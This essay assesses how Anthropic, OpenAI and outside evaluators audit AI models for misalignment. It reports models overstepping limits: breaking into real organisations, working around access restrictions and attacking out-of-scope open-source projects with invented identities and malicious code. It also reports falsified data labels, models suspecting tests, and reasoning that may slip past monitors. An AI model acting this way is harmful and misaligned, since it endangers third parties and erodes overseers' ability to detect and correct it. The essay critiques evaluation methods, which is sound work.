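No developer knows in advance what hidden flaws its new model has, so readers have to judge a published audit by how the developer ran it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reports that the audit now has roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and says the testing "still has limits".

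Adding scenarios makes the audit more likely to provoke a given behaviour, but it doesn't make the judge better at recognising it. Unless readers know what share of each kind of fault the judge detects, they can't tell whether the model with the best scores has fewer faults or just ones that the judge detects less often.

Other tests in the same release give a more mixed picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, includes tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the usual extra safeguards. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. This doesn't contradict the audit, which averages over many other situations, but the audit's headline result doesn't show it.

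A system card from Anthropic lists other evidence besides the audit, including reports from pilot users, monitoring of internal use and a review of training data. It also has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". A model may well spot a gap in a report about itself, and asking it to look takes little effort, but its approval is much weaker evidence if it shares the judge's errors.

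Real incidents, unlike its earlier audits, led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In its next system card, Anthropic raised the estimate from "very low" to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after such disclosures.

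### An index of Claude's work, rated by Claude

Anthropic also uses its models to measure how much of its research they do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models made the ratings.

A constant tendency to overrate Claude's role couldn't easily produce a rise that steep. But the material being rated also changed. If newer models describe their contributions more confidently in the records the rater reads, the index will rise even if they contribute no more. Anthropic could check this by having researchers rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing Claude's ratings, and by having one fixed rater score both the February and the August work.

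METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, mainly by testing it on long, difficult tasks. Anthropic says outside testing was consistent with its own finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. This result is compatible with the 26%, because leading a project doesn't necessarily make it go twice as fast, but it doesn't validate the ratings.

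### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on a set of narrower tests, most of which tempt the model into one kind of misbehaviour. It compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
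| Attacked a planted target that was off limits | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them. The third came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. For this test, OpenAI took very hard hacking problems and added a forbidden shortcut, a nearby service that the model could attack to get the answer. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match this test, although it did penalise cheating in general.

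OpenAI's wording became more careful after the launch. On the launch page, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra "in 0% of cases". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, called Astra stronger at staying within its authorised scope, without a caveat on that point. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its limitations to explain that the zero comes from two planted services in unusually difficult problems and "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary".

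The card's own results show that a measured rate of zero can be unreliable. In simulated office work, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without instructions about when to ask for confirmation, and in 0.3% of runs with them. The instructions are meant to make Astra more careful, so the 0.0% was probably low by chance.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, so the rate depends heavily on how a scenario is written.

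### Who judged Astra

OpenAI's broadest test replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task. A language model simulated the tool results, and an automated monitor rated the misbehaviour in each turn from 0 to 4. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's at 3 or higher, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol.

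These flag counts depend on the monitor's sensitivity as well as on the models' behaviour. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to catch Astra only 47% as often as Sol to produce these counts (34/73). That would be a large drop in sensitivity, and Astra's better results on tests of its actions suggest that at least some of the improvement is real, but we can't tell how much from the flags alone.

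The monitor never gave either model a 4, its rating for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says this rating has appeared only as a false alarm or in synthetic cases made to test the monitor. The synthetic cases could be used to probe the monitor for blind spots, but the card's alignment section doesn't report what share of them it caught, or how often its ratings agree with people's.

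OpenAI also used one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check that the simulation was realistic. It gave Sol pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This shows that the simulation often fooled Sol, but not that it fooled Astra. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so Astra may have been noticing things that Sol missed. Excluding every task in which either model expressed suspicion didn't remove Astra's advantage (57% fewer serious flags), but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

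GPT-5.4 Thinking read Astra's reasoning for signs that Astra had behaved well because of how it expected to be graded. OpenAI cautions that this method relies on interpreting the reasoning and can't establish cause. All three of these models come from OpenAI, which also made the target, and models from the same company tend to share more errors.

### Outside evaluators and independent errors

Companies can also have other organisations test their models. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with their own internal evaluations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's half, reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with harmful requests than comparable Claude models did. OpenAI's half, published on 27 August,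 covered jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming and conflicting instructions. Chronist's *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation* says the aim was to observe each model's tendencies, not to rank the models strictly.

An exchange like this tests each model on scenarios its developer didn't write. It also gives each company a reason to look hard for faults, since the other's model is a competitor. Anthropic's finding in favour of o3 is more credible because it went against Anthropic's own interest. But if a company scores a rival's model with its usual judge, it will miss the faults that judge can't recognise, as it does in its own model.

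An auditor can be organisationally independent of the developer without its errors being independent of the developer's, and the reverse is also possible. An outside institute that borrows the developer's scenarios and judge has no motive to hide a bad result, but it may never see one because it shares their blind spots. An employee of the developer who compares transcripts with server logs can find what the judge missed, but may be under pressure not to publish it.

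The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed how much new scenarios can add. It tested Astra in simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside the challenge, inventing identities and making useful contributions to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly.

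AISI's tests also reversed the ranking of Astra and Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, in AISI's published results, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's planted-target test had found 0% for Astra and 55.4% for Sol. Sol's lower rate in AISI's tests may partly reflect less skill, because AISI counted only completed attacks. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know whether it would do the same in a real one. Even so, someone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have wrongly predicted Astra's behavior in AISI's.

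AISI, a British government body, ran this test on OpenAI's model with a version of Petri, software that began at Anthropic. Language models simulated every tool. Sharing software makes results easier to compare, but the three organisations could overlook the same fault if they also share Petri's standard scenarios or use the same model as judge. AISI avoided the first risk by writing its own scenarios.

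Outside evaluators often have little time or freedom. Apollo had three days with Astra, and 41% to 51% of samples included suspicion that the model was being tested, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR didn't try to assess the model's alignment, so its work doesn't check the behavioural audit.

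Evaluators who work inside a company could have more time and access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Embedded evaluators might be able to see training data, which helped the successful teams in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

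Whether they find what the company's audit misses will depend on how they use that access. Rather than rerun the audit with the same judge, they could slip in models with planted behaviours, without telling the staff who run it, and count how many the audit finds. They could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge scored as harmless.
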